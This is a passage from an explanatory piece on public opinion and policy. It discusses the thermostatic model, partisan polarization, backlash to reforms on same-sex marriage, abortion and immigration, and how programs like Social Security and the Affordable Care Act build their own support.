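| Crime, by education | No diploma +65, high school +67, more than high school +62 | 0.50 |

In the seven fields other than welfare, high and low earners were only about three points apart on average. Party made much more difference. Democrats and Republicans were 21 points apart on defense, but their opinions still tended to change in the same years.

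Crime looks like the opposite case. The groups agreed on the level, but their opinions moved together only loosely. The most likely reason is that opinion on crime hardly changed over these three decades, so much of the yearly variation in each group was sampling error.

A high correlation means that groups move at the same time, but one may still move much further than another. Net support for health spending typically differed from its average by 12 points among Republicans, 8 among Democrats and 6 among independents. Republicans therefore contributed more than their share to national swings on health. On welfare, Democrats varied most.

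Differences in the level of groups' opinions can matter a good deal for policy even when those opinions move in parallel. In a simulation by Soroka and Wlezien, welfare spending rose by 18% when policymakers switched from following high earners' views on welfare to following middle earners' views. Parallel movement also makes it hard to tell which group politicians follow. If rich and poor both start wanting more spending in the same year, a budget increase could be a response to either.

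Van Hauwaert and colleagues cite similar findings that opinion moves in parallel among men and women and among people of different ideologies, as well as evidence of parallel movement from across Europe. The studies of men and women include one from 2010 by Paul Kellstedt and others, and the studies of ideology include *Partisan Moods* (2012) by Joseph Ura and Christopher Ellis.

Redistribution is a harder test than schools or hospitals because it takes money from some groups and gives it to others. In *The Public as Thermostat 2.0*, Van Hauwaert and Romero-Vidal divided people in seven West European countries by household income and compared their opinions with redistribution policy. They found that the public and policy responded to each other, but that this pattern did not fit lower and higher earners equally well. So it may be a mistake to assume that everyone responds the same way when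 a policy's benefits and costs fall on different groups.

### How polarization could break the loop

Party loyalty could interfere with the thermostatic response if people welcome whatever their own side does, or if they react only when the other side governs.

However, people can welcome a policy without wanting more of it. Suppose a Democrat thinks health spending is too low, then says it is about right after a Democratic president raises it. She has supported her party and also behaved as the thermostatic model predicts. In the Niskanen Center interview, Soroka described someone who approved of what Biden had done on immigration but wished he had done more. That person can be annoyed with Biden and still want less additional change than before.

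Under the equation $R = P^* - P$, loyalty stops the response only if supporters raise their preferred level of policy by at least as much as the government raises policy. Suppose policy rises by 10 units under a Democratic president. If Democrats raise their preferred level by 4, their demand for more falls by 6. If they raise it by 10, their demand doesn't change, and if they raise it by 15, their demand rises by 5.

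Some voters may do this, like the Danish voters who turned against unemployment insurance along with their parties.

The effect of this on the national figure would depend on the size of each group. In the table, Democrats and Republicans are each 40% of the public and independents are 20%. A Democratic government has just raised social spending, and the entries are changes in net support for raising it further.

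| What Democrats do | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React like everyone else | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Do not react | 0 | −10 | −10 | −6 |
| Want more | +10 | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Want much more | +20 | −10 | −10 | +2 |

National opinion still looks thermostatic when Democrats don't react at all, though the response is weaker. It looks slightly thermostatic even when they move up by 10 points instead of down. The two parties then cancel each other out, and the entire national response comes from independents, who are a fifth of the public. That fall would be too small to notice in a single year's poll. The national response disappears when Democrats move up by 15 points. Beyond that, the public as a whole seems to respond to getting more by wanting still more.

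Suppose that people react only against the other party's policies. In a simple example without independents, each Democratic president raises spending and each Republican president cuts it back to where it was. Supporters of the governing party never react, and opponents move 10 points against the change.

After a Democratic term, Republicans are at −10 and Democrats at 0. After a Republican term, Democrats have moved to +10 and Republicans are still at −10. Spending and the national average are back where they started, but the parties are 20 points further apart. After two more terms, they are 40 points further apart than at the start. Over the four terms, the national average has gone from 0 to −5 and back twice, so a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the public was still responding thermostatically.

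American opinion between 1973 and 2004 does not fit the idea that only the opposition reacts. If only the opposition reacted, Democrats and Republicans would never move in the same year, and their opinions would drift in opposite directions over time. But on welfare and defense, the correlations among Democrats, Republicans and independents averaged close to 0.9. For the average to be that high, the correlation between Democrats and Republicans must have been at least about 0.6, even if independents tracked both perfectly. These figures stop in 2004, however, and the parties' supporters may have grown apart in the two decades since.

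### What partisans have done

Soroka and Wlezien's later work on *Information and Democracy* looked at how each party's supporters react to spending. Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that the supporters' thermostatic responses were "virtually identical", which he considered perhaps the most striking finding in comparing groups. He thought it might help explain this that Fox and MSNBC carried similar signals about spending.

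They did find that the media signal affected Republicans more than Democrats, with independents in between. Republicans therefore seem to react more to news content other than the budget. When interviewed in 2022, the two researchers had not yet studied why. If coverage became less accurate, this difference might stop the parties from moving together, even if everyone still reacted to policy.

Partisans diverge much more clearly when they judge the economy. In *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability*, Ang, Reeves and colleagues (2022) found that a change of party in the White House made Republicans more positive about the economy and Democrats more negative. The effects were modest, and most people's views were stable.

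The shift in how Democrats and Republicans rated the economy after Donald Trump's victory in 2024 was unusually sharp. According to PsyPost, the two groups switched positions. The political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether survey respondents were just showing support for their party and concluded that most of the gap came from real differences in judgment.

If people can sincerely change their view of the economy because of who is president, they might also change their view of how much the government spends. Democrats who refuse to believe that a Republican president has raised the health budget would keep asking for an increase. But these studies are only indirect evidence about the thermostatic response, because they measure how people think the economy is going, while net support compares current policy with what a person wants. Someone can become gloomier about the economy without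 changing her mind about school budgets.

Partisan shifts in economic expectations create a problem for researchers, who have often used these expectations as a stand-in for the preferred level of social spending. If Democrats become gloomier and Republicans more cheerful whenever a Republican wins, the two changes may nearly cancel out in the national average. The average could also move just because one party's supporters changed more than the other's. The stand-in would then reflect party loyalty as well as economic confidence, making an equation that uses it less reliable.

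Opinion in different groups can move in the same direction for different reasons. Support for foreign trade rose among both liberals and Republicans around the start of Trump's second term, but perhaps only the liberals were reacting against policy.

### A weaker response or a different one?

The best evidence on whether the response has survived polarization comes from Van Hauwaert and colleagues' study of social spending. Their data run to 2019 and include many years when the parties were already far apart. The public still reacted to total social spending. It also reacted to the president's party, a response that seems to have emerged only since Wlezien's 1995 study.

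Polarization among politicians could even make it easier for people to react to the president's party, because that party predicts changes in spending better when the parties are further apart. So polarization may have made loyal partisans less willing to react while giving everyone else a clearer reason to do so.

The study's main estimate is an average over more than forty years, so it does not show that the reaction to spending is as strong as it used to be. A strong response before 1995 and a weak one afterward could give the same average as a steady response throughout. Estimating the two periods separately would leave only about twenty years of data for each, and the margins of error would probably be too wide to tell a moderate decline from no change.

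The Biden years are the best reason to suspect that the reaction has weakened, since policy mood stayed liberal despite higher spending under a Democrat. Democrats may have moved far enough left to cancel out a reaction among everyone else, as in the table's last two rows. But the pandemic may also have led people in both parties to want more services. Comparing Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same spending questions before and after the increase would help distinguish these explanations. If party loyalty was the cause, Democrats should have moved left while Republicans moved right. A general rise in demand for services should instead have weakened the reaction in both parties.

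Through 2019, the American public still responded to social spending, and its response had probably become more partisan in origin. It is much less clear whether the response has also weakened.

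## Do social reforms provoke a backlash?

American support for same-sex marriage rose for about 25 years while the law moved in the same direction. Gallup's series begins at 27% in 1996, according to Newsday, and Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* reports 71% in 2023, the same as in 2022. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004, and the Supreme Court extended the right nationwide in 2015 in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

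Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, describe how scholars often warned new social movements that an early legal victory could turn the public against them and even lead to harsher rules than before. That would be much worse for a movement than a thermostatic response.

### Four possible reactions

In a backlash, the public's preferred level of policy falls, whereas in a thermostatic response it stays the same. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash as a large, lasting shift of opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo.

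The opposite of a backlash is legitimation, in which support rises because the law has changed. People may take the law as a sign of what is normal or fair. In polarization, some people move toward the reform and others move away from it.

In the earlier example, the public wants policy at 60 and a reform moves it from 40 to 50, so demand for change is 20 before the reform. The table uses invented numbers to show what each reaction would look like.

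| Reaction | Preferred level after the reform ($P^*$) | Demand for further change ($R$) | Gap between two halves of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Backlash | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| Legitimation | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Polarization | 60 on average (70 and 50) | 10 on average | 20 |

Demand for further change falls in every row, so a fall alone is not enough to tell a backlash from ordinary satisfaction. But pollsters usually ask whether same-sex marriage should be legal. Like asking whether democracy is desirable, this is closer to a question about $P^*$ than about demand for further change. The long rise in support therefore does not contradict the thermostatic model.

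Average opinion can also obscure polarization between groups. A 1989 study by Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki found that after *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, Catholics became more opposed to abortion and Protestants more supportive. Ura describes the study in *Backlash and Legitimation*.

If support was already rising before a reform, a further rise afterward does not show that the reform had any effect. Barclay and Flores, in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization*, use "consensus" for the case where the law follows changing opinion and the trend continues as before. A backlash would slow or reverse the rise, while legitimation would speed it up. Researchers therefore need to compare the trend before and after the law, or compare places that changed their law with places that did not.

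### Looking for a backlash in 2013

Bishin and colleagues ran an experiment shortly before the Supreme Court ruled on two same-sex marriage cases in June 2013. Each participant read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalized gay rights in Oregon, and in another, the state legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as the neutral comparison. Participants then said how warmly they felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

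The real rulings, which largely favored gay rights, allowed a second test. In the days afterward, the researchers gave the gun control story to new participants and compared their answers with those collected before the rulings. Neither test showed a backlash, even among people in groups inclined to dislike gay men and lesbians.

One of the researchers, Charles Anthony Smith, concluded that "rights should be demanded without hesitation", according to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. By 2013 Americans had been hearing about same-sex marriage for twenty years, so they could not have learned much from one more story. A survey taken within days of a ruling would also miss a slow reaction. The researchers did check older survey data for a backlash early in the debate and found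 none.

Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, interviewed the same people before and after the 2013 rulings. Hostility toward gay men and lesbians fell most in states that had introduced same-sex marriage between the interviews. Comparing states is better than tracking a single national trend, because people in every state heard about the Supreme Court but only some saw their own state's law change. *Backlash or a Positive Response?* reports that surveys of Nebraskans also found more support after *Obergefell*, two years later, than before it. Nebraska is a conservative state, but the study had no comparison state, so the increase could be part of the national trend.

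### Does it matter who changed the law?

*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used about a million responses to online bias tests over 12 years. The tests measured explicit bias, meaning what people said about gay people, and implicit bias, inferred from how quickly they paired words and images. States legalized same-sex marriage in different years, so the researchers could compare the trend in each state before and after legalization there.

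Both kinds of anti-gay bias were already falling or stable before states legalized same-sex marriage, and they fell about twice as fast afterward. In the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court required them to in 2015, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.* (2019).

People may accept a reform from their own state and resent one from outside. But support was also lowest in many of those 15 states, so people there may have objected to the reform whoever made it. The 35 states that legalized same-sex marriage earlier did not all do so by their own decision. Only 19 recognized it by January 2014, and federal judges ordered it in many of the states that followed. The participants chose to visit a website about bias, so the size of either change may not hold for the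 general public.

In a 2017 study, Barclay and Flores separated court decisions from legislation more directly. They estimated support for same-sex marriage in every state and Washington, DC, from 1992 to 2015 by combining national polls with data on the age, education and other characteristics of each state's residents. The table shows how support changed, other things being equal.

| Event in a state | Change in support (percentage points) |
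|---|---|
| Legislature passes same-sex marriage or civil unions | +5.10 that year |
| State's highest court rules in favor of either | −1.89 that year |
| Voters ban same-sex marriage in the state constitution | −3.41 that year |
| Each year that same-sex marriage remains legal | +1.18 |
| Each year that a constitutional ban remains in force | +0.26 |

A court ruling appears to reduce support by less than it grows in two years, and the initial drop is barely statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.97. The estimated gain after legislation is probably too large, because legislators tend to act when opinion is already moving toward their position.

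The yearly gain of 1.18 points needs even more caution, because average support across the states rose by almost the same amount, 1.19 points a year, or about 26 points in 22 years. The equation partly accounts for national change by including the number of states that had each kind of law, but it has no separate term for the general upward trend. Some of what looks like legitimation may therefore be growth that would have happened anyway. The results fit consensus or legitimation but are hard to reconcile with a lasting backlash.

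### Marriage and partnership in Europe

Some European countries gave same-sex couples a separate legal status, registered partnership, before they legalized same-sex marriage. Abou-Chadi and Finnigan (2019), in *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians*, argue that the two reforms should affect opinion differently, because a partnership law marks out gay people as a distinct group that receives new benefits, whereas marriage brings them into an institution that everyone shares. They found that attitudes toward gay people improved after countries legalized same-sex marriage.

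*Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* used surveys from 2002 to 2016 to compare European countries that recognized same-sex couples at different times. It also found that attitudes improved after recognition. In countries with less gender equality, they improved most among conservative groups, where one would expect a backlash. By contrast, *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, which used international surveys from 1989 to 2014, found that laws improved attitudes only among people who were already supportive. The first pattern would narrow the gap between groups, while the second would widen it. Neither study shows the public turning against gay people because the law changed.

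### The Republican decline since 2022

American support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and most of the change came from Republicans. Gallup recorded majority support among Republicans only in 2021 and 2022, at 55% both times, and by 2026 their support had fallen to 37%. FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* reports that from 2022 to 2026 independents' support fell six points to 67%, while Democrats' stayed at 87%.

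The 18-point fall in Republican support over four years is large and has lasted, but it lacks the triggering event that Bishin and colleagues' definition of backlash requires. Same-sex marriage had been legal nationwide since 2015, and Republican support kept rising for several years afterward. Congress did pass a law in December 2022 to protect existing marriages, but it changed little for most couples.

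A reaction against the party in power doesn't explain the decline well either. Support began falling under Joe Biden, a Democrat, but did not recover when Donald Trump returned to office. Republican politicians may have changed their voters' minds, perhaps as arguments about transgender people affected views of gay rights more generally. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and colleagues argued that politicians and organized groups create much of what journalists describe as public backlash. They were explaining loud opposition without a matching change in mass opinion, but since 2022 opinion among ordinary Republicans has changed too.

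### How opinion follows the Supreme Court

Joseph Ura's 2014 study used a single equation to test for both thermostatic reactions to court decisions, where opinion moves against them, and legitimizing reactions, where it moves toward them. He counted the Supreme Court decisions that made the front page of the *New York Times*, subtracted conservative ones from liberal ones, removed the long-term average, and kept a running total. He did the same for major laws passed by Congress. He related both totals to yearly changes in policy mood from 1956 to 2009, controlling for inflation and unemployment.

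One extra liberal decision lowered mood by 0.09 points in the same year, meaning that the public became slightly more conservative. This effect faded by 28% a year, and at the same speed a positive effect built up toward +0.09 points. Adding the two gives the effect after $k$ years:

$$m_k = 0.09 - 0.18 \times 0.72^k$$

The effect on mood is −0.09 at first, −0.04 after one year and almost zero after two. It then rises to +0.02 after three years and +0.055 after five, so mood ends up more liberal than it would have been without the decision. A major liberal law had the opposite long-run effect, lowering mood by 0.26 points. On these estimates, the public reacts against laws passed by Congress but eventually moves in the direction of the Court's decisions.

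Ura's explanation is that the Court's connection with the Constitution lends authority to its decisions. Cases that did not reach the front page had no reliable effect, as one would expect if people have to hear about a decision to respond to it. An earlier study by Thomas Marshall found a similar pattern in polls about 18 specific cases. Support for the Court's position was 7.4 points lower at first and then rose 2.2 points a year, which would return it to its original level after about three and a half years.

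But the effects are small. In a typical year, there are about five more decisions in one direction than the other, enough to move mood by half a point. Mood also covers many issues, so the result doesn't show that people come to accept a particular ruling. The running total of decisions changes slowly, so its long-run effect is hard to distinguish from that of other slow changes, such as younger generations replacing older ones.

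Supreme Court rulings persuade some people more than others. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* reports an experiment in which people learned that the Court had upheld an affirmative action policy. Support for the policy rose only among Democrats, and Republicans thought less of the Court. Zilis (2018), in *Protecting minority rights can undermine the legitimacy of the Supreme Court*, found that the Court also lost standing among people who dislike gay people after it ruled for gay rights. Some of the anger at a reform may therefore be directed at the institution that made it, while opinion of the reform itself hardly changes.

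### Abortion after *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and let states ban abortion. About a dozen states soon banned almost all abortions. Public opinion on abortion had changed little until then. In one long-running survey, 49% of Americans in 1972 and 43% in 2016 thought a woman should be able to get an abortion if she could not afford more children.

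Each January, Gallup measures relative preferences on abortion by asking whether people are satisfied with the country's abortion policies and, if not, whether they want stricter or less strict laws. The share who were dissatisfied and wanted less strict laws rose from 30% in 2022 to 46% in 2023. Views of abortion itself moved much less in Gallup's annual May polls.

| Year | Call themselves "pro-choice" | Say abortion is morally acceptable | Want it legal under any circumstances |
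|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49% | 47% | 32% |
| 2022 | 55% | 52% | 35% |
| 2023 | 52% | 54% | 34% |
| 2024 | 54% | 54% | 35% |
| 2025 | 51% | 49% | 30% |

The thermostatic model predicts a large change in $R$ alongside a small one in $P^*$. Most people who wanted looser laws in 2023 had probably not changed their view of abortion, but the laws had become stricter. The 2022 poll in the table began just as a draft of the ruling leaked, so some of the reaction came before any law had changed.

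The public's reaction could not directly affect the Court, whose members serve for life, but it did affect policy in some states. In August 2022, 59% of voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have ended the state constitution's protection of abortion.

Ura's estimates suggest that opinion should start moving toward the Court's position around the third year. All three measures in the table fell in 2025, which fits that timing, but they fell by only three to five points, and a single poll has a margin of error of about four. The Court also had less authority with the public than it had for most of the period Ura studied. In June 2022, shortly before the ruling, only 25% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it.

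### Immigration under Trump and Biden

Unlike opinion on marriage, opinion on immigration has swung back and forth. Gallup measures $R$ each summer by asking whether people want immigration increased, decreased or kept at its present level. The last column is net support for more immigration.

| Year | President | Want more | Want less | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | 21% | 38% | −17 |
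| 2017 | Trump | 24% | 35% | −11 |
| 2018 | Trump | 28% | 29% | −1 |
| 2019 | Trump | 27% | 35% | −8 |
| 2020 | Trump | 34% | 28% | +6 |
| 2021 | Biden | 33% | 31% | +2 |
| 2022 | Biden | 27% | 38% | −11 |
| 2023 | Biden | 26% | 41% | −15 |
| 2024 | Biden | 16% | 55% | −39 |
| 2025 | Trump | 26% | 30% | −4 |

Public demand for immigration rose during Trump's first term, when he restricted it. It fell under Biden, when officials recorded more than two million encounters with migrants at the southern border two years in a row. It then recovered by 35 points within months of Trump's return. Arrivals are an imperfect measure of policy, as are asylum refusals in Britain, which depend partly on who applies. But most Americans probably judge immigration policy by the arrivals they see on the news.

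A reaction to the president's party would produce the same swings. But more than half of the fall came between 2023 and 2024, well after Biden took office, which favors a reaction to events. Republicans also made immigration a main theme of the 2024 campaign, which may have sped up the reaction.

The 2025 poll is more informative. In a year, the share of people who wanted less immigration fell from 88% to 48% among Republicans, from 50% to 30% among independents and from 28% to 16% among Democrats. Republicans moved furthest, so the change was not mainly a reaction by Trump's opponents. Many Republicans seem to have decided they had got what they wanted, whether because they had heard that border crossings were down or because they trusted Trump to have reduced immigration.

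The share calling immigration itself a good thing for the country also rose, from 64% to 79% in the same year. If people had only been reacting to policy, that share should have stayed about the same. Either the public's preferred level changed too, or people express their feelings about current events whatever question they are asked.

### Restriction against liberalization

Restricting a right might provoke a stronger reaction than expanding one, because people tend to feel a loss more than an equal gain. The response to *Dobbs* fits this idea. *Roe*, which expanded abortion rights, divided religious groups but did not clearly shift average support in the year of the decision.

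Opinion on gay rights does not fit the thermostatic pattern. Support for same-sex marriage fell in the year a state banned it, and barely recovered while the ban was in force. A study that Ura cites found something similar in national opinion, which became more conservative both after the Supreme Court upheld laws against gay sex in 1986 and after it struck such laws down in 2003.

The difference may be whether people lost something they already had. *Dobbs* took away a right people had held for almost fifty years. Most bans on same-sex marriage prohibited something the state had never allowed, so daily life did not change. The campaigns for the bans may also have persuaded some voters. There is no sign of an asymmetry on immigration, where opinion moved a long way both after controls were tightened and after they were loosened.

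The public became more liberal on abortion after *Dobbs*, even though a Democrat was president. Party control cannot explain this shift, because a public that simply reacted against the president's party would have become more conservative. People could still have blamed Republicans, since Republican presidents had appointed the justices who overturned *Roe*, but they would have had to know who had changed the policy.

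### Questions of amount and questions of principle

Public opinion on social policy is most clearly thermostatic when the policy is a matter of amount, such as how many immigrants a country admits each year. Someone who wants a moderate number will ask for fewer when arrivals surge and more when the government closes the border.

A right to marry allows far fewer intermediate options. Opinion on such questions can move in one direction for decades, as it did on equal rights for women and Black Americans, which Atkinson and colleagues classed as issues of long-term cultural change. The law may speed up this change, and couples who marry gain a reason to defend the right, much as people who receive some benefits come to support them. But the decline in Republican support since 2022 shows that a trend can reverse within one party without any new reform to react against.

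Abortion falls between the two. Most people want some limits but not a ban, so changing the law strongly affects whether they want it stricter or looser.

The contrast between gay rights and immigration may also be partly due to the questions, since only the immigration question is about further change. The British Election Study has asked whether equal opportunities for women, ethnic minorities and gay people have gone too far or not far enough. Someone who supports equality can truthfully answer that question differently after a reform, so a thermostatic response would be easier to see.

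## When does a policy create its own support?

A self-reinforcing policy raises support for itself by creating beneficiaries, habits or norms. For example, a retired couple who live on a state pension have a strong reason to oppose cuts to it, whatever they thought of the program when it began. Such a policy can still fit the thermostatic model, because a program can satisfy people's demand for more and also make them unwilling to go back.

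### How programs gain defenders

E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) reviewed the research that grew out of this idea and distinguished two ways policies affect politics. Resource effects come from the money, time or organization that a policy gives people, and from their incentive to protect it. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy, such as who deserves help or what government ought to do. A monthly pension has a resource effect on the person who receives it. It also has an interpretive effect if the public comes to think of pensions as something workers have earned, and this can influence people who don't receive one.

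Organizations often form around a policy after it starts. Pierson mentions American Civil War veterans, who organized to demand better pensions after Congress had already made them more generous. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a reason to join. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, attracted members partly by selling health insurance that filled gaps in government coverage. New policies can also create organized opponents. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulations that covered many industries at once, and executives who had never worked together formed groups to fight them.

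People also make plans that are expensive to undo. American workers' contributions pay for the pensions of current retirees. Suppose these contributions take 10% of wages, and the government wants to replace them with private accounts that also cost 10%. The retirees would still need their pensions, so workers would have to pay 20% during the transition. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem and argues that it made privatization unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain toward private pensions because its earnings-related state scheme was too young to create the same problem.

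A worker might like private accounts in principle and still vote to keep the public system because leaving it costs too much. In a poll she would look like any other supporter. Pierson adds that such lock-in often ends debate over alternatives, so researchers looking for political conflict may miss the lock-in.

### Social Security and older Americans

Older Americans were once among the poorest and least politically powerful people in the country. According to Harvard Magazine's *Making Things Happen* (2003), political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* that Social Security, the federal pension program enacted in 1935, changed this.

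In her account, the pension gave older people more income and let them retire, which left them more time for politics. They also became more interested in what the government did, because their living now depended on a government program. Age became a politically useful category, so parties and interest groups began to contact older people as a group. In the 1980s and 1990s, politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Older people responded with a surge of letters to their representatives, which no other age group did, and the letters helped defeat the cuts.

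The pattern by income supports her explanation. Richer people usually take more part in politics. But when Social Security is at issue, older people with low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, give money to campaigns and write letters, according to Campbell's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network. Social Security makes up more of their income, so they have more to lose. Free time alone is unlikely to explain why poorer retirees are the most active on this issue.

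The process began before Social Security was a large program. Congress repeatedly expanded it in the 1950s, adding occupations and raising benefits. *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a study of letters to Congress from that decade, found that public pressure helped produce these changes and that the changes led more people to feel entitled to make demands.

This kind of feedback can protect a program without changing average opinion. Suppose 20 of every 100 people are retired and all want to protect pensions, while the other 80 are evenly divided. If everyone writes to Congress equally often, 60% of the letters defend pensions. If retired people write five times as often as everyone else, 78% do. A poll would find the same opinions in both cases, but a legislator would face much more pressure to protect pensions in the second.

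But more participation does not always help the program. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* examined Old-Age Assistance, which paid benefits to poor older people under Franklin Roosevelt. In Republican-leaning counties, the program lost Roosevelt votes because it mobilized older Republican recipients, who voted against him.

### When support does not appear

In 1996 Congress limited how long poor families could receive cash welfare and required recipients to work. Voters had long complained that welfare lacked such rules, and some Democrats expected these changes to make the public more generous toward the poor. Joe Soss and Sanford Schram (2007) found that the changes made Americans no more willing to spend on welfare, no warmer toward recipients and no more favorable to the Democrats.

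Soss and Schram attribute this result to welfare being visible but distant. Most people had heard of it, but few received it or knew someone who did, so the reform changed little in their lives. The result also fits poorly with the thermostatic model, which predicts that people will want more welfare after the government restricts it. But the model's evidence on welfare comes from changes in spending, while the reform mostly changed the conditions for receiving money.

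A policy can also lose support because of its own effects. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) described three ways this can happen:

- The policy imposes losses that its designers did not foresee on groups able to organize against it.
- Politicians draw attention to those losses, and voters, who mind losses more than equal gains, react strongly.
- New alternatives become available, so the existing policy no longer looks like the only practical choice.

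In a backlash, people's preferred level of the policy falls. If a new road floods a driver's street, she may wish nobody had built it, whereas a satisfied driver only stops asking for more roads.

Larsen (2019) tried to measure how large these effects usually are in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*. He collected 578 estimates, from 65 published studies, of how policies affect individuals' political attitudes or participation. Where he could calculate a test statistic, the median was 1.62, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so most of those estimates were not statistically significant.

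For the 94 estimates he could standardize, a difference of one standard deviation in policy went with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome. In his simplest model, the effect is about 0.07 for general political attitudes, 0.12 for attitudes toward policies and 0.17 for participation. Campbell's account of Social Security therefore concerns participation, the kind of outcome that policies seem to affect most.

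Even these small averages may be too high, because journals tend to prefer significant results and Larsen left out unpublished work. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they could not show opinion changing after a policy began. When social policies affected support for social policy, they raised it more often than they lowered it. But Larsen excluded studies of national averages, including Soroka and Wlezien's, so his count cannot show whether self-reinforcing effects are more common than thermostatic ones. He found no sign that personal experience of a policy produced larger effects, which is some evidence against Soss and Schram's explanation. However, few studies followed the same people as their experience changed.

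### Wanting less expansion but opposing cuts

The equation $R = P^* - P$ allows for both mechanisms. Suppose a one-unit increase in policy raises the preferred level by $c$. As with party loyalty, demand for more still falls as long as $c$ is below 1, even though the policy has created some support for itself.

Suppose again that the public wants policy at 60 but it stands at 40. A new law raises it to 55, and a later government repeals the law. The table compares a public whose preferred level never changes with one where $c$ is 0.4. It assumes the added support lasts after repeal because people have come to rely on the law.

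| | Policy ($P$) | Preferred level and demand for more, $c = 0$ | Preferred level and demand for more, $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 40 | 60, so $R$ = 20 | 60, so $R$ = 20 |
| After the law | 55 | 60, so $R$ = 5 | 66, so $R$ = 11 |
| After repeal | 40 | 60, so $R$ = 20 | 66, so $R$ = 26 |

In the last column, the law reduces demand for more from 20 to 11, so a pollster would find a thermostatic response. But repeal leaves demand 6 points higher than it was before the law existed, and that increase is the self-reinforcing part. Measuring it requires comparing demand at the same level of policy before and after people have lived with the program, and governments rarely provide that comparison.

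Self-reinforcement also changes where the loop settles. If politicians keep raising policy until demand for more reaches zero, they stop at

$$P = 40 + \frac{20}{1 - c}$$

With $c$ at 0.4, people stop wanting further expansion at about 73, well above the 60 they first wanted. A cut back to 60 would then leave them 13 points short of what they now want. If $c$ were 1 or more, demand for expansion would never reach zero.

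The public would also push policy to 73 if its preferred level never moved but it noticed only 60% of each increase. Polls taken along the way would look the same as if the preferred level had risen. Once people learned how far policy had gone, they would want it reduced if they had overlooked part of the increase, but not if they had come to value it. The preferred level may also rise because people adapt to a slow change, without gaining anything from the program.

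In *Beyond Positive and Negative*, Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi (2021) argue that researchers have confused these reactions by sorting them all into positive and negative feedback. They call feedback accelerating if a policy makes people want more of it, self-reinforcing if people want to keep it but not expand it, and self-undermining if people turn against it. They point out that lower demand for new spending in a generous welfare state may only mean that people are satisfied. Scandinavian governments, for example, have opened some public services to private providers but have not dismantled the welfare state.

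Busemeyer and colleagues compared opinion and spending in 21 rich countries, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 on whether government should spend more or less in four fields. They grouped people by age, education and social class, and related each group's average answer to spending over the previous five years. The table gives the results with all economic controls included.

| Field | Where the field's own budget was larger | Where total social spending was larger |
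|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Less demand for more spending | No reliable difference |
| Pensions | No reliable difference | Less demand for more spending |
| Health | Somewhat less demand, but not consistently | No reliable difference |
| Education | No reliable difference | More demand, after three years or longer |

The results for unemployment benefits and pensions look thermostatic. The result for education looks like accelerating feedback, perhaps because education is a newer priority for welfare states and has more room to grow. But citizens of countries with large social budgets may instead feel that schools have missed out, because much of the money goes to pensions and health care. The education result was no longer statistically significant when Busemeyer and colleagues removed groups of fewer than 20 people.

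These are mostly comparisons between countries, so a national tradition of valuing education could explain both the spending and the opinion. The survey question also measures $R$, which makes it hard to tell when people want less expansion but also resist cuts more. Someone who would fight any cut and someone who hardly cares could both answer "the same as now". In 2006, up to 60% of Danes asked about unemployment benefits gave that answer.

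*Positive returns and equilibrium*, another study of public opinion and social spending in rich democracies, argues that opinion and spending can reinforce each other and still settle into a balance. It applies this idea to cuts as well as expansion. A cut would then lower the preferred level of spending in the equation, so people would want less of the spending restored than the thermostatic model predicts.

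### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows both mechanisms. It subsidized private insurance for people who bought their own and paid for states to extend Medicaid to more low-income people. These main benefits began only in 2014, so the law had opponents but few beneficiaries for almost four years.

Tesler reports that support for government health care fell during Obama's presidency in three separate surveys. This fits a thermostatic response, although many people may have reacted to Obama more than to the Affordable Care Act. The law also created losers when, in late 2013, insurers canceled plans that did not meet its standards, after Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them. Republicans emphasized the broken promise, a pattern close to the one Jacobs and Weaver describe.

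Support for the law rose when Republicans gained the power to repeal it. By 2017 supporters outnumbered opponents for the first time since 2010, according to an analysis by Ruy Teixeira that Busemeyer and colleagues cite. A repeal bill failed in the Senate that July by 49 votes to 51. Both mechanisms predict this rise in support, since people who expect less government provision should want more of it, and people with coverage should want to keep it.

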